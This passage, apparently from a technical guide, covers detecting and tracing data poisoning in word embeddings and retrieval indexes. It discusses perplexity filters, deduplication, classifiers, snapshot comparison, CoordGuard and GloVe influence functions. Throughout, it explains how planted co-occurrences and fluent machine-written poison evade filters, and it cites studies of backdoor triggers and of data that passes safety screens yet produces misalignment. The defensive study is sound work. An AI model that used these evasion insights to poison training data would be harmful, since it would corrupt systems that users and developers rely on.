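The similarity score of two documents is the number of runs of consecutive words they share, divided by the number that occur in either. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), which describes a collection of Somali web pages, uses runs of three words and treats documents as near-copies if they score at least 0.80. Keeping one document from each group of near-copies removed 10.6% of the collection.

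The share of text that screening removes depends heavily on the collection. In *From Zero to Hero* (2026), a project to build Armenian language models, the same rules removed 22.4% of an Armenian collection but 0.9% of a Russian collection from the same crawler. For *Olmo 3* (2025), an open language model, exact matching removed 66% of documents and near-copy matching removed 24% of the rest. Removing these copies loses little distinct content, because one copy of each text remains.

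Removing duplicates works against poison that repeats. One website in the study by Zhang, Jiang and colleagues served a small pool of junk pages under many addresses, so 179 stored pages contained only 55 distinct documents. Poison Fountain and Nepenthes generate new text for each request or address, and only 16 of their 525 stored pages were duplicates. In tests by Graf and colleagues, removing duplicates by comparing whole documents did not affect how many planted comments survived, presumably because the articles around the comments differed.

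To find repeated comments, a team has to compare passages instead of pages. *Olmo 3* includes a further round of matching that looks for repeated strings within documents. Short passages also need a lower threshold than whole pages. Two 11-word lines that differ in one middle word share 6 of their 12 distinct three-word runs, a score of 0.5, so they would not match at a threshold of 0.80. A lower threshold catches more repeated lines but also removes harmless stock phrases. The team can check a sample of the removed lines to see whether the threshold is too low.

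### Counting words and word pairs

Schuster and colleagues checked whether their attacks made a word's frequency jump, as a crude attack would. The added text raised a target word's count by at most 13% in the résumé-search attack and 3% in the translation attack, and the average increases were much smaller. The text that created shared contexts added at most a few appearances of any word except the source word.

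The source word's own count rises more, but the rise is hard to interpret if the word is new, because new words appear on Twitter all the time and some quickly become popular. In the Twitter collection that Schuster and colleagues used, a word that appeared 2,500 times would be about the 10,000th most common, about as common as the misspelling "incase".

Counts of word pairs reveal more than counts of single words. In the "aspirin" example, 20 planted co-occurrences raised the count for "aspirin" and "bow" from 1 to 21, which is a large change even if "aspirin" is common. The attack can also work without placing the source and target words together, so the monitor has to compare all the words that appear near the source word with those in an earlier copy of the text.

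Monitoring every word would produce too many alarms. The 50,000 most common words form about 1.25 billion pairs, of which roughly 1% occur in Wikipedia. If a monitor flagged one in a thousand of those 12.5 million pairs, someone would have to review 12,500 alarms. Monitoring only a few hundred terms whose neighbours matter to the product is more practical.

A team can use clean text to set the threshold. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested a screen that compares word counts in a suspect dataset with those in a reference dataset. They set its cutoff so that it flagged 5% of the examples in another clean dataset. A team with two trusted snapshots could compare them in the same way and choose a cutoff that produces no more alarms than its staff can review. If staff review flagged text instead of deleting it automatically, false alarms take up their time but don't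 remove good text.

### Perplexity filters

A perplexity filter removes text that a language model finds hard to predict. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) Σ ln p(xᵢ) )

where p(xᵢ) is the probability the model gave to token xᵢ after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 40 means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to choose among 40 equally likely tokens.

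The sequences planted in Schuster and colleagues' 2020 attack were ungrammatical, so they tended to have high perplexity. Filtering the Twitter data with GPT-2 removed 80% of the unaltered attack text, but also 20% of the real tweets.

Suppose 1,000 of a collection's 2 million lines are poisoned. At those rates, the filter removes 800 of them and leaves 200. It also discards about 400,000 good lines, roughly 500 for each poisoned line it removes, so reviewing the discarded lines by hand would be a slow way to find the attack.

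The remaining 200 lines could still matter, because the effect of planted text depends on the logarithm of the counts. If a filter removed 80% of the planted co-occurrences in the "aspirin" example, leaving 4 per musical word instead of 20, the cosine with "violin" would fall only from 0.78 to 0.55. That drop could be enough to lose a high neighbour rank, but "aspirin" would still be in the wrong region.

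Schuster and colleagues also tested a much harsher filter, which removed half the corpus by dropping every line with a perplexity above the median. They took 2 million random tweets, picked 20 fairly common target words, and tried to make an invented word the nearest neighbour of each in a skip-gram embedding. They repeated the test with three versions of the attack text altered to look more natural.

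| Attack text | Median rank without filter | Median rank after dropping half the corpus | Real text lost in removing 80% of the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 1 | Most invented words had no vector | 20% |
| Altered, version A | 1 | 2 | 70% |
| Altered, version B | 2 | 56 | 66% |
| Altered, version C | 1 | 670 | 50% |

The perplexity filter mostly blocked the unaltered attack, partly because the training program gave no vector to words that appeared fewer than five times. The attack used only about 41 sequences per word, and after filtering, more than half of the invented words fell below that limit. A minimum count is therefore useful alongside a perplexity filter when the attack is small.

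The filter was nearly useless against version A. Removing 80% of that attack text would also remove 70% of the real text. In the example with 2 million lines, that would leave 200 poisoned lines among about 600,000, so the poisoned share would fall only from 0.05% to 0.033%. With the unaltered attack text, it would fall to 0.0125%.

These results come from one experiment on tweets, which are full of slang and fragments. The same filter would probably discard less of a well-edited source such as Wikipedia.

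### Why fluent text gets through

Text has low perplexity when a language model assigns high probability to its tokens, and language models write by choosing such tokens. Different models learn from similar text, so one model's output usually has low perplexity under another. An attacker who uses a language model to write the poison may therefore produce text with lower perplexity than the genuine text around it.

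*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) measured perplexity with GPT-2 and found an average of 40.0 for human-written samples and 30.2 for machine-written ones. *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also found lower perplexity for machine-written text across several search datasets.

Deliberately bad text can also have lower perplexity than ordinary text. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues found that Poison Fountain's text had a median perplexity of 31, compared with 42 for the web pages in FineWeb. In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models* (2025), biased answers written for an attack had an average perplexity of 7.8, compared with 14.1 for the harmless answers. Chaudhari and colleagues found that a perplexity cutoff that removed 15% of their poisoned reasoning examples also removed 18%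 of the clean ones, which is slightly worse than discarding examples at random.

Perplexity filters can still catch crude poison. *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP* (2025), which defends search collections, uses a perplexity cutoff of 200 because passages from an older attack method had scored above 1,000. When only part of a text is planted, the text's overall perplexity can look normal. *Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation against Poisoning Attacks* (2025) therefore splits each text in two and flags it if the difference in perplexity between the halves is unusual for clean text. This comparison can miss poison when both halves score high, so the method also needs an ordinary perplexity limit.

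A filter that also discards text with unusually low perplexity would remove some of the best text in the collection. *Relevance Supervision* found that passages marked as good answers to search queries had lower perplexity than other passages, probably because they often come from edited sources.

### Setting the cutoff, and a cheaper substitute

*BhashaKritika* (2025), a project that generates training text in Indian languages, scored a clean sample in each language and set the cutoff at the 80th percentile, which discards 20% of text that resembles the sample. It then raised the cutoff for languages in which the filter was flagging good text. Other teams can use the same method to set a cutoff from whatever loss of clean text they are willing to accept. To measure how much poison the filter catches at that cutoff, they also need to score examples of poison, both crude and fluent.

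Scoring a large collection with a language model is slow. Seo, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering*, replaced the model with word frequencies. If p(x) is token x's share of the whole corpus, their program computes two numbers for each document:

μ = mean of ln p(x), σ = standard deviation of p(x)

It then discards documents far from the median on either number. This took 0.25 hours on 6 billion tokens, compared with 216 GPU hours for perplexity.

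Documents with unusual values of σ were often lists of nouns without sentence structure. This filter might therefore catch many of the unaltered 2020 sequences with little computation. Seo and colleagues designed it to remove noise and did not test it on poisoned text. Because it ignores word order, it cannot detect a fluent sentence that places a word among unrelated ones.

### Classifiers and language models as judges

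A classifier can learn to score documents for a topic or style. Many web pipelines use one to select high-quality text, but a quality score is a poor defence against well-written falsehoods. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues had three people check 322 samples from Poison Fountain, and 68% contained a false claim, broken logic or a misused programming function. The quality classifier from one public pipeline still passed 42.6% of Poison Fountain's text, compared with 11.2% of real English web pages. Much of the faulty text imitates technical documentation, and the classifier seems to give that style high scores.

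Classifiers do better when the team knows which topic to remove. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a classifier to remove harmful information about weapons of mass destruction. This cut the trained model's accuracy on a test of harmful knowledge by 33% relative to random guessing, without damaging its useful abilities. Planted neighbours are harder to filter out because they don't belong to any one topic. For example, "aspirin" and "violin" are both harmless subjects, and a sentence that mentions both is harmless too.

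Work on topic filters can still help in choosing a threshold. A common choice is the threshold with the best F1 score, but in *DETER* (2026), a study that filtered out medical text, it would have left 15% of the medical documents in the training set. The researchers instead used a stricter filter that removed 99% of the medical documents and a fifth of all tokens. On the test data, only 45% of the documents it removed were medical. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) also used a very low threshold, flagging a document if any part of it scored above 0.0105, and removed about 5% of one training set. A strict filter also suits poison when a few surviving examples can do most of the damage, but only if the classifier can recognise the poison.

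A filter can also discard data when none of it is poisoned. *TraceGuard* (2026) screens pairs of images and captions, the kind of data used to train CLIP. In its developers' tests on clean data, it removed 5% to 10% of each single-source collection and 20% of a mixed one. Teams often train on mixed sources, so they should measure false alarms on the mixture they plan to use.

Language models can read for meaning, but they can't yet judge faulty text reliably. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues gave six models the same instructions as the human checkers. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models' agreement with the human labels ranged from 0.16 to 0.57, while the people agreed with one another at 0.92. In tests by Draganov and colleagues, word counts and language-model judges stopped standard poisoning attacks but not every kind of attack. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues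 (2026), in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, showed that training data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned. The judge may also have been trained on poisoned public text, a risk that Schuster and colleagues raised about language-model filters in 2020.

These judges screened text for errors, bias or harmful intent. A team protecting an embedding should instead check whether each term appears in its usual sense and near its usual words, though none of these studies tested a judge on that task. Word-pair monitoring can identify the watched terms whose nearby words have changed, so that the judge or a person has to read only the new sentences containing those terms, not the whole corpus.

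## Testing a trained embedding for planted neighbours

No text screen catches everything, so a team also needs to test the finished embedding. In the 2020 attacks, planted text raised the cosine similarity of two chosen words far more than ordinary training noise does, so checking one suspected pair is easy. Finding a planted pair that nobody suspects is harder, because a vocabulary of 400,000 words has about 80 billion pairs, and many of them look odd or change over time for harmless reasons.

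### Why benchmark scores miss a planted neighbour

Developers often judge word vectors by whether their cosine similarities agree with people's ratings of word pairs. Wendlandt, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2018), in *Factors Influencing the Surprising Instability of Word Embeddings*, used three sets of rated pairs, with 287, 353 and 771 pairs. Together they contain at most 2,822 different words, or 0.7% of a vocabulary of 400,000. The newest set dates from 2012, so none contains the name of a recent drug or product.

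Analogy tests are larger but have the same weakness. In the thesis *Word Embeddings*, Rettenmeier (2020) ran word2vec 128 times on English Wikipedia. The average analogy score was 71.89%, with a standard deviation between runs of 0.20 percentage points, or about 40 questions on a test of roughly 20,000. A poisoned word would have to cause more than 40 wrong answers before its effect stood out from ordinary variation, and most words don't appear in the test.

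Testing the system that uses the vectors doesn't solve this either. In the experiment on company names in tweets, the attack caused many false place labels but hardly changed the recognisers' overall scores.

### How much neighbours change between runs

The obvious alternative is to look for neighbours that don't belong. But training starts from random numbers, so two runs on the same text produce different neighbour lists. Wendlandt and colleagues measured this by comparing a word's ten nearest neighbours in two embeddings, A and B:

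overlap = |A ∩ B| / 10

Three word2vec models trained on arts articles from the New York Times shared, on average, only four of the ten nearest neighbours of "international" between any two models. One list included "chairwoman" and another "glimmerglass", the name of an opera festival. Either word would look suspicious to someone who saw only one list.

Wendlandt and colleagues found that rarer words generally had less stable neighbours, but even words with 100 to 200 occurrences were often unstable. Stability varied greatly among words of medium frequency. In a model of 2,521 words, frequency alone explained less than 1% of the variation in overlap, while all the factors together explained about 30%. GloVe was the most stable of the three methods they tested.

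Lee and Sun (2019), in *Understanding the Stability of Medical Concept Embeddings*, found a similar pattern for 25,491 medical concepts in research abstracts. They used a stricter measure, counting a neighbour only if it appeared in all three word2vec runs. Most concepts with over 1,000 occurrences had an overlap above 50%. For those with fewer than 100, the overlap ranged from 0% to 100%. "Knee joint operation" occurred 32 times and "anaesthesia procedure" 10,377 times, yet both had an overlap of 80%.

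Lee and Sun attribute part of the difference to how varied a concept's contexts are. Varied contexts move a vector in different directions during training, while a few consistent ones can keep it in place. If so, an attacker who repeats the same contexts could plant a very stable neighbour, so a neighbour that appears in every run may not be genuine.

Changing the training text alters a word's neighbours more than changing the random start does. For *Analyzing the Surprising Variability in Word Embedding Stability Across Languages*, Burdick, Kummerfeld and Mihalcea (2020) trained GloVe on separate samples of 100,000 Wikipedia sentences in each of 26 languages. Neighbour lists from different samples overlapped by an average of only 2.46% in Vietnamese, the most stable language, and 0.58% in Korean, the least stable. On collections this small, a test that compares neighbour lists from different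 samples would flag almost every word.

### Why cosine similarity is a better measure than neighbour overlap

Overlap is easy to understand, but it depends on both how much the cosine similarities changed and how closely bunched a word's neighbours are. Between two of Rettenmeier's word2vec runs, "spin" fell from rank 12 to rank 29 among the neighbours of "momentum". Its cosine fell only from 0.569 to 0.546, but many other words had cosines in that range.

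Rettenmeier tested how much bunching matters by calculating the overlap each word would have if every pair of words had the same amount of noise. For the nearest neighbour, the calculated and measured overlaps correlated at 0.968 or higher in all seven languages and with all three training methods. Most of the variation in overlap between words therefore came from the spacing of their neighbours, so a low overlap doesn't mean a word's vector is unusually noisy.

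Comparing cosine similarities avoids this problem. The table gives the typical (root mean square) difference in a pair's cosine between two embeddings trained on Polish Wikipedia, calculated from Rettenmeier's measurements. In the last column, each embedding was trained on a random sample of the documents, drawn with replacement, so some documents appeared several times and others not at all.

| Method | Same text, same order | Same text, shuffled | Resampled documents |
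|---|---|---|---|
| Word2vec | 0.013 | 0.030 | 0.057 |
| GloVe | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.079 |
| fastText | 0.034 | 0.039 | 0.049 |

For comparison, the attacks by Schuster and colleagues used up to 1,250 planted sequences and raised the cosine between source and target by an average of 0.64 in GloVe, 0.50 in skip-gram and 0.45 in CBOW. The smallest of these increases is more than five times the largest difference in the table.

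When models were trained on the same text, the noise in a word's cosine similarities hardly depended on the word's frequency. When the documents were resampled, rare words changed more than common ones in word2vec and GloVe, but not in fastText, which builds a word's vector from fragments that it shares with other words. A team that compares word2vec or GloVe embeddings trained on different text therefore needs a higher threshold for rare words.

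### Error bars from a single run

Vallebueno, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2024), in *Statistical Uncertainty in Word Embeddings*, estimate the uncertainty of GloVe vectors without retraining. Their method, GloVe-V, holds the context vectors and bias terms fixed. Finding a word's vector then becomes an ordinary regression on the logarithms of its co-occurrence counts, with a standard formula for the uncertainty of the result:

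Σᵢ = σᵢ² ( Σⱼ f(X_ij) w̃ⱼ w̃ⱼᵀ )⁻¹

Here σᵢ² measures how badly the vector for word i fits its counts, and the sum runs over the words that appear near it. More co-occurrences make the sum larger and the uncertainty smaller. A program can use Σᵢ to calculate an error bar for any cosine similarity.

These error bars can show that a precise rank is unreliable. Vallebueno and colleagues ranked healthcare occupations by closeness to "doctor" in embeddings of twentieth-century American English, and the top three scored too similarly to be ordered reliably.

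The method requires the co-occurrence table, which a team that downloads finished vectors usually doesn't have. It also works only for words that have more distinct context words than the vector has dimensions. In a collection of New York Times articles, 96% of words qualified with 50-dimensional vectors, but only 36% with 300-dimensional ones. The excluded words are rare ones, which are also the easiest to poison. The formula also doesn't distinguish planted counts from genuine ones, so a narrow error bar means only that a neighbour fits the text well, even if some of that text was planted.

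### Innocent causes of odd neighbours

Some odd neighbours come from a word's second meaning. Burdick and colleagues trained three GloVe models on different parts of English Wikipedia and looked up "rock". Most of the neighbours were related to music, such as "punk" and "indie", but "sedimentary" appeared in one list and "climbing" in two. A reviewer who thinks of "rock" only as music might suspect that poisoning put those two words there.

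Other odd neighbours arise because a word is too rare in the training text. A language model's vocabulary can contain tokens that hardly occur in that text, for instance because the developers built the vocabulary from a different collection of text. Training barely moves the input vectors of these under-trained tokens from their random starting points, so their neighbours may be meaningless. Very rare words in static embeddings have much the same problem.

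Words also change meaning or acquire new associations. Linguists who study this with embeddings have to separate real change from noise too. One influential study found that rarer words change meaning faster, but critics attributed the result to unstable embeddings. Rettenmeier averaged vectors over several runs to reduce the noise and still found the pattern. If rarer words do change faster, they will cause more false alarms even in a test that allows for training noise.

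Errors in scanning and translation can link unrelated words in a way that looks deliberate. The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has no scientific meaning, but it had appeared in 22 papers by April 2025. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) traces it to two papers from the 1950s that were printed in columns. Scanning software apparently read across the columns and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in Iranian papers, probably through a separate translation error, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

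Snoswell and colleagues gave language models passages from the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently produced the phrase, while the older GPT-2 and BERT did not. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still repeated the error. The researchers consider Common Crawl the most likely source. They tested only what the models wrote, so it isn't known whether the two terms became neighbours in any embedding.

Retraction Watch (2025) describes the phrase as a "fingerprint" that suggests a paper came from a paper mill, a business that sells fake research. But nobody seems to have been trying to influence a model. Expert review doesn't always settle such cases. The publisher Elsevier first defended the phrase as a short way of saying "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper in question was about bacterial cellulose, and later issued a correction.

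### A procedure for comparing snapshots

A team that trains its own vectors can look for changes too large to be noise. The procedure below combines methods from the studies above, but nobody appears to have tested it against planted text.

The team first trains several embeddings on the same snapshot, each with a different random start, and records the mean and standard deviation of each cosine of interest. Repeated training is practical for static vectors. Schuster and colleagues needed about four hours on 12 processor cores to count co-occurrences in Wikipedia and train GloVe, and the counting is needed only once per snapshot. Longer training also reduces the differences between runs. In Rettenmeier's tests of word2vec in six languages, going from five to ten passes over the text reduced them by 9% to 17%. Repeated runs can't reveal poison by themselves, because every run uses the same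 planted text.

Next, the team does the same with an older snapshot. For each word, it takes the ten nearest neighbours in the new embedding and looks up their cosines in the old one, which shows whether an unrelated word has moved close. It then repeats the comparison starting from the ten old neighbours, because an attack that moves a company name away from other companies may be easier to see in what the name has left. With r runs per snapshot, the change in a cosine relative to the noise is

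z = (c_new − c_old) / √( (s²_new + s²_old) / r )

where c is the mean cosine over the runs and s its standard deviation. Over 32 runs, the cosine between "momentum" and "inertia" had a standard deviation of 0.010. With five runs per snapshot, the bottom of the fraction would be about 0.006, so a change of only 0.02 would give a z above 3.

A threshold of 3 would be far too sensitive, because legitimate edits to the text can change a cosine by 0.02. The team should instead use two snapshots it trusts to set separate thresholds for rare and common words. For example, it could choose the change that only 1% of words exceed between those snapshots. The figures for resampled documents are probably too high, since each sample leaves out about 37% of the documents and most monthly updates change much less.

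Comparing each snapshot with the previous one can miss an attacker who adds text slowly. A rise of 0.45 in similarity, spread evenly over twelve monthly snapshots, would be less than 0.04 a month. Comparing against a fixed older snapshot helps, although more genuine changes will also have built up since then. An attacker would find an even rise hard to produce, because the first planted co-occurrences have the most effect.

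Comparing snapshots may show no change if the older one already contains the poison. A word poisoned from its first appearance has no earlier vector to compare, which is a serious gap because new names are the easiest words to move.

### Testing words that have no history

The team can check whether a new word's neighbour depends on a few documents by training several embeddings on resampled documents, as in the last column of the table, and looking for neighbours that disappear. Vallebueno and colleagues point out that this kind of resampling gives high uncertainty when a word is very common in only a few documents, since many samples leave most of those documents out.

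Each bootstrap sample has about a 37% chance of omitting a given document. If a planted link depends on one document, there is a 90% chance that at least one of five samples will omit it. That chance falls to 23% if the link depends on three documents and a sample must omit them all. The test is nearly useless against an attacker who posts on hundreds of pages. Resampling whole websites or accounts would catch an attacker who uses many pages of one site. Genuine new names will trigger both versions of the test, because at first only a few sources mention them.

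Another option is to train separate embeddings on separate sources and compare them. If a drug's odd neighbour appears in vectors trained on forum posts but not in those trained on news, the forum posts are worth checking for planted text. Such a difference can also arise without poisoning. Wendlandt and colleagues found much less overlap between embeddings trained on different kinds of text than between those trained on the same kind.

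A team that only downloads vectors can't run most of these tests. It can compare two published sets, but with one run of each, it can't measure how much results vary between training runs. The sets may also differ in their sources and settings, so only very large changes are worth investigating.

### Reviewing a watch list by hand

People have to make the final judgement, but they can check only a small part of the vocabulary, so they should work from a watch list of terms whose neighbours affect decisions, such as the company's and its competitors' products, drug names, people's names, and common search terms. For each term, the reviewer reads its ten nearest neighbours. Because neighbour rank is not symmetric, the reviewer should also check which words have the term in their own top ten.

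If the list has 500 terms and a reviewer checks ten neighbours for each, at five seconds per neighbour, the review would take about seven hours. This is manageable after each retraining, even without a statistical test to choose the words.

The reviewer needs to know the subject. Most people would think "Litoria" looks wrong beside "frog", but it is a genus of frogs. A drug listed next to a disease it doesn't treat may look right to anyone but a pharmacist. A list of the ten nearest neighbours also misses a planted word at rank 37, the median for the smaller attack on skip-gram. An attacker can also target a word whose neighbours the reviewer doesn't check.

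A team could test a sentence encoder by comparing its vectors for a fixed list of phrases before and after retraining. The studies above measured noise only in static vectors, so the team itself would have to measure the encoder's noise.

### Why most alarms are false when a test covers every word

Suppose a vocabulary of 400,000 words contains 20 poisoned ones. A test catches 95% of poisoned words and wrongly flags 1% of clean ones. It will flag

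20 × 0.95 = 19 poisoned words

399,980 × 0.01 ≈ 4,000 clean words

Only 19 of about 4,019 flagged words are poisoned (0.47%), so a reviewer would look at about 210 clean words for every poisoned one. The test is accurate on any single word, but there are so many clean words that even a small error rate produces thousands of false alarms.

Using a watch list changes the result if poisoned words are more common on the list than in the rest of the vocabulary, which is reasonable to assume when an attacker wants to affect something valuable. The table applies the same test to a list of 500 words.

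| Poisoned words on the list | Average true alarms | Average false alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.5 | 4.9 | 66% |
| 5 | 4.8 | 5.0 | 49% |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | 16% |

If the 500 words were chosen at random, the list would contain an average of 0.025 poisoned words, and the share of real alarms would still be 0.47%. The list helps only to the extent that the team correctly guesses which words an attacker would target. Even with 5 of the 20 poisoned words on the list, the team would not examine the other 15.

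Flagging only words that fail two tests would also reduce false alarms. If the tests' errors were independent, only 0.01% of clean words would fail both. Across the whole vocabulary, that would leave about 40 false alarms and 18 true ones, so 31% of alarms would be true. In practice the errors won't be independent, because a rare or ambiguous word is likely to fail any test based on its neighbours.

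The rates of 95% and 1% are invented for the example. A team can estimate its own rate of false alarms from trusted snapshots. To estimate how many poisoned words the test would catch, the team has to poison a private copy of the text and run the test on the copy.

### What the geometry of embeddings can reveal

Some detectors look for groups of texts whose vectors lie unusually close together. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2027) uses this method to find planted documents in a search index. In the main experiment, an attacker wrote three passages per question, all supporting the same false answer, and the search step gave the top five passages to a language model. At least one false passage reached the top five for 94.1% of the questions, and all three did for 52.9%.

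Their detector, CoordGuard, gives each pair of retrieved passages a score:

W_ij = S_ij × min(s_i, s_j)

S_ij is the cosine similarity of passages i and j, and s_i and s_j are their similarities to the question. The score is high only if the passages are close to each other and both are close to the question. CoordGuard links pairs whose scores are well above the median for that question, then removes the linked group that looks most coordinated.

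When at least one false passage was retrieved, the model gave the attacker's answer 57.6% of the time without CoordGuard and 16.7% with it. But genuine passages about the same fact also lie close together, so CoordGuard removed passages from about 90% of clean searches, and accuracy on clean searches fell from 32.8% to 19.2%. A version that acted only on unusually high scores kept accuracy at 31.5% but let the attack succeed 33.1% of the time.

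The score only partly separates attacked searches from clean ones. A randomly chosen attacked search scored higher than a randomly chosen clean one 66% to 74% of the time, depending on the embedding, where guessing would give 50%. At a setting that flagged 10% of clean searches, CoordGuard flagged 51% of attacked ones. If one search in a thousand were attacked, only about 0.5% of the searches it flagged would be attacked ones, much the same as in the word example.

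These results don't settle whether geometry can reveal poisoned training text. Li and colleagues assume the attacker can't alter the encoder that computes the similarities, but data poisoning changes the vectors being compared. CoordGuard also looks for several planted items that support each other, but a planted neighbour may be the only false word in a list of genuine ones. CoordGuard did worst on the nearest equivalent in their experiment, a single false passage. The attack succeeded 21.3% of the time with one false passage, compared with 6.7% with two and 8.1% with three.

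Poisoned training data can leave visible clusters, at least when it contains triggers. *Measuring Impacts of Poisoning on Model Parameters and Neuron Activations* (2024) examined CodeBERT, a model for computer code, after training it on examples with five types of trigger. In the poisoned model, the vectors of test samples with triggers formed about five separate clusters, while in a clean model they were scattered at random. The researchers already had samples containing the triggers, which a defender who doesn't know the triggers can't easily produce, and a poisoned word vector has no trigger to look for.

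Knowing which phrase is under attack helps a reviewer find poisoned examples, but only somewhat. Wallace and colleagues ranked training examples by how close their vectors were to those of sentences containing the phrase. A reviewer working down that ranking would have had to inspect 1,555 examples to find 42 of the 50 poisoned ones.

No published study appears to have tested a detector on planted word neighbours. Schuster and colleagues showed how to create them and tested filters on the raw text, while the noise studies used only unpoisoned embeddings. The planted changes are large enough that a snapshot comparison would probably catch many attacks on established words, but its detection and false alarm rates are unknown.

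## Tracing a planted neighbour to its source and repairing the embedding

When a review of neighbour lists turns up an unrelated pair, such as "aspirin" and "violin", the team has to find the text that brought the words together and decide whether someone planted it. For a rare word, a few quick checks may be enough. For a common word, an influence function can rank documents by their estimated effect on the pair. All of these methods need the training text, so a team that only downloaded the vectors has to ask the publisher for help or go straight to repair.

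### Cheap checks

The team can start by listing every passage that contains the rarer word, which is probably the source word. Planted passages need not contain the other word. Sorting the passages by website, account and date makes repeated wording or a sudden burst of posts easier to see. If nothing looks odd, the team should do the same for the other word.

A plain scan is practical for a few billion words, but larger collections need an index. *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded* (2026) describes one called Infini-gram, which answers a query in about 30 milliseconds. Infini-gram counts only exact matches, so it misses a copy of a sentence that has a curly quote instead of a straight one. SimpleTrace, a tool described in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026), also finds documents that match after it standardises spaces and characters. An offline index returns nothing,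 so the team should confirm that the index works before trusting a count of zero.

The next check is which contexts the two words share. From the matrix M, a program can calculate how much each context word j contributes to the second-order estimate:

share of j = M_sj M_tj / Σ M_sk M_tk

The sum runs over all context words k. In the "aspirin" example, "bow", "string" and "concert" account for the whole similarity. The team can then look up which documents supplied the counts of "aspirin" with those three words. The association is probably real if the counts come from twenty established news sites, but if they come from one new account, the team has good reason to test that account's text by retraining.

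To test a source, the team subtracts its counts from the table, trains GloVe again and measures the pair's cosine. Testing eight sources with five runs each takes 40 training runs, or at most 160 hours on 12 processor cores, based on the four hours Schuster and colleagues needed for Wikipedia. The team should also remove the same amount of randomly chosen text for comparison, because any change to the text moves the vectors a little.

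This test can miss poison that is spread over several sources. Suppose two websites each supply half of the 20 planted co-occurrences per musical word. Leaving out one website lowers the cosine only from 0.78 to 0.70, because of the logarithm. If no single source makes much difference, the team should leave out several at once.

### An influence function for GloVe

Retraining the embedding without each document in turn would take far too long. An influence function instead uses the existing embedding to estimate how removing a document would change it. Brunet and colleagues developed one for GloVe to find the documents responsible for gender stereotypes.

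Training stops near the point where the error is lowest, so the slope of the error there is about zero. Removing a document changes the counts and therefore the error, so the slope at that point is no longer zero. Dividing the new slope by the curvature (how fast the slope changes) gives the approximate distance to the new lowest point. With many parameters, the curvature is a square table called the Hessian, and dividing by it means multiplying by its inverse.

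The Hessian of a full GloVe model is far too large to work with. A model with V words and vectors of D numbers has 2V(D + 1) parameters, because each word has two vectors and two bias terms. The model in the larger of the two experiments had about 86 million parameters, so its Hessian would have about 86 million rows and as many columns.

Brunet and colleagues avoided this by treating the context vectors and bias terms as constants. The error for word i then depends only on its own vector w_i, so the Hessian is block-diagonal. It splits into V separate blocks of D × D numbers, with zeros everywhere else. In GloVe's notation from earlier, the slope and curvature for word i are

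g_i(X) = Σ 2 f(X_ij) (w_i · w̃_j + b_i + b̃_j − ln X_ij) w̃_j

H_i = Σ 2 f(X_ij) w̃_j w̃_jᵀ

where both sums run over the context words j. To estimate the effect of removing document k, the program subtracts that document's counts, giving X′ = X − X⁽ᵏ⁾, and updates the vector:

w_i′ ≈ w_i − H_i⁻¹ ( g_i(X′) − g_i(X) )

Words whose counts don't change keep their old vectors, so the program updates only the words of interest that occur in the document. Each update involves a table of 200 × 200 numbers instead of 86 million × 86 million. The program then recalculates the bias score with the new vectors, and the difference from the original score is the document's estimated influence.

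### Predicted and actual changes

Brunet and colleagues tested the method on a 2017 copy of Simple English Wikipedia (29,344 articles, 17 million tokens) and on 20 years of the New York Times (1.4 million articles, 976 million tokens). The main bias score measured how much closer science words were to male words, and arts words to female words, than the other way round.

They tested the estimates by removing sets of 10 to 10,000 documents, because the effect of removing a single typical document is smaller than the difference between two training runs. They trained five new embeddings without each set and compared the average score with the prediction. For the sets chosen by the method, the squared correlation between predicted and actual scores was at least 0.986 for both collections and both biases tested. Removing the documents changed the score significantly for 38 of these 40 sets, compared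 with 2 of 36 random sets. The method underestimated the change when removing the documents reversed the bias, but it still ranked the sets correctly.

A simpler method, which predicted the change from PMI values alone, did much worse. Removing the ten Wikipedia articles it selected reduced the bias score by 4%, while removing the ten that the influence function selected reduced it by 40%.

The documents chosen for GloVe also affected the bias in word2vec. After the researchers removed 10,000 New York Times articles, less than 1% of the collection, the bias score in CBOW vectors fell from 1.35 to 0.11. A team that uses word2vec could therefore train a GloVe model on the same text just to find suspicious documents, then retrain word2vec without them.

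Some of the most influential articles contained none of the science or arts words in the test, only synonyms for them. Many of the others contained "astronomy" or "hers", the rarest words in their groups.

### Adapting the method to a suspect pair

To trace a planted neighbour, a team would replace the bias score with the cosine similarity of the suspect pair:

influence of document k = cos(s, t) − cos(s′, t′)

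Here s′ and t′ are the updated vectors. The program can skip every document that contains neither word. A large positive value means the document helped bring the words together.

The team needs the count table, the context vectors and the bias terms, which aren't in a file that gives one finished vector per word. If the embedding uses the sum of each word's two vectors, the program should update the context vector too. The same formula should work with the roles of the word and context vectors reversed, since the two sets of vectors are equivalent when the context window is symmetric, as Brunet and colleagues note.

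Nobody appears to have tested this adaptation on planted text. It will probably be less accurate, because a bias score averages over dozens of words and a suspect pair has only two. The formula also assumes that the counts change only slightly, but planted text can supply most of a rare word's appearances. Calculating H_i from the new counts should help, because GloVe's error is a sum of squares and this gives the exact minimum when the other parameters are fixed. The calculation fails for some rare words, as it does in GloVe-V, because they have too few distinct context words for H_i to have an inverse.

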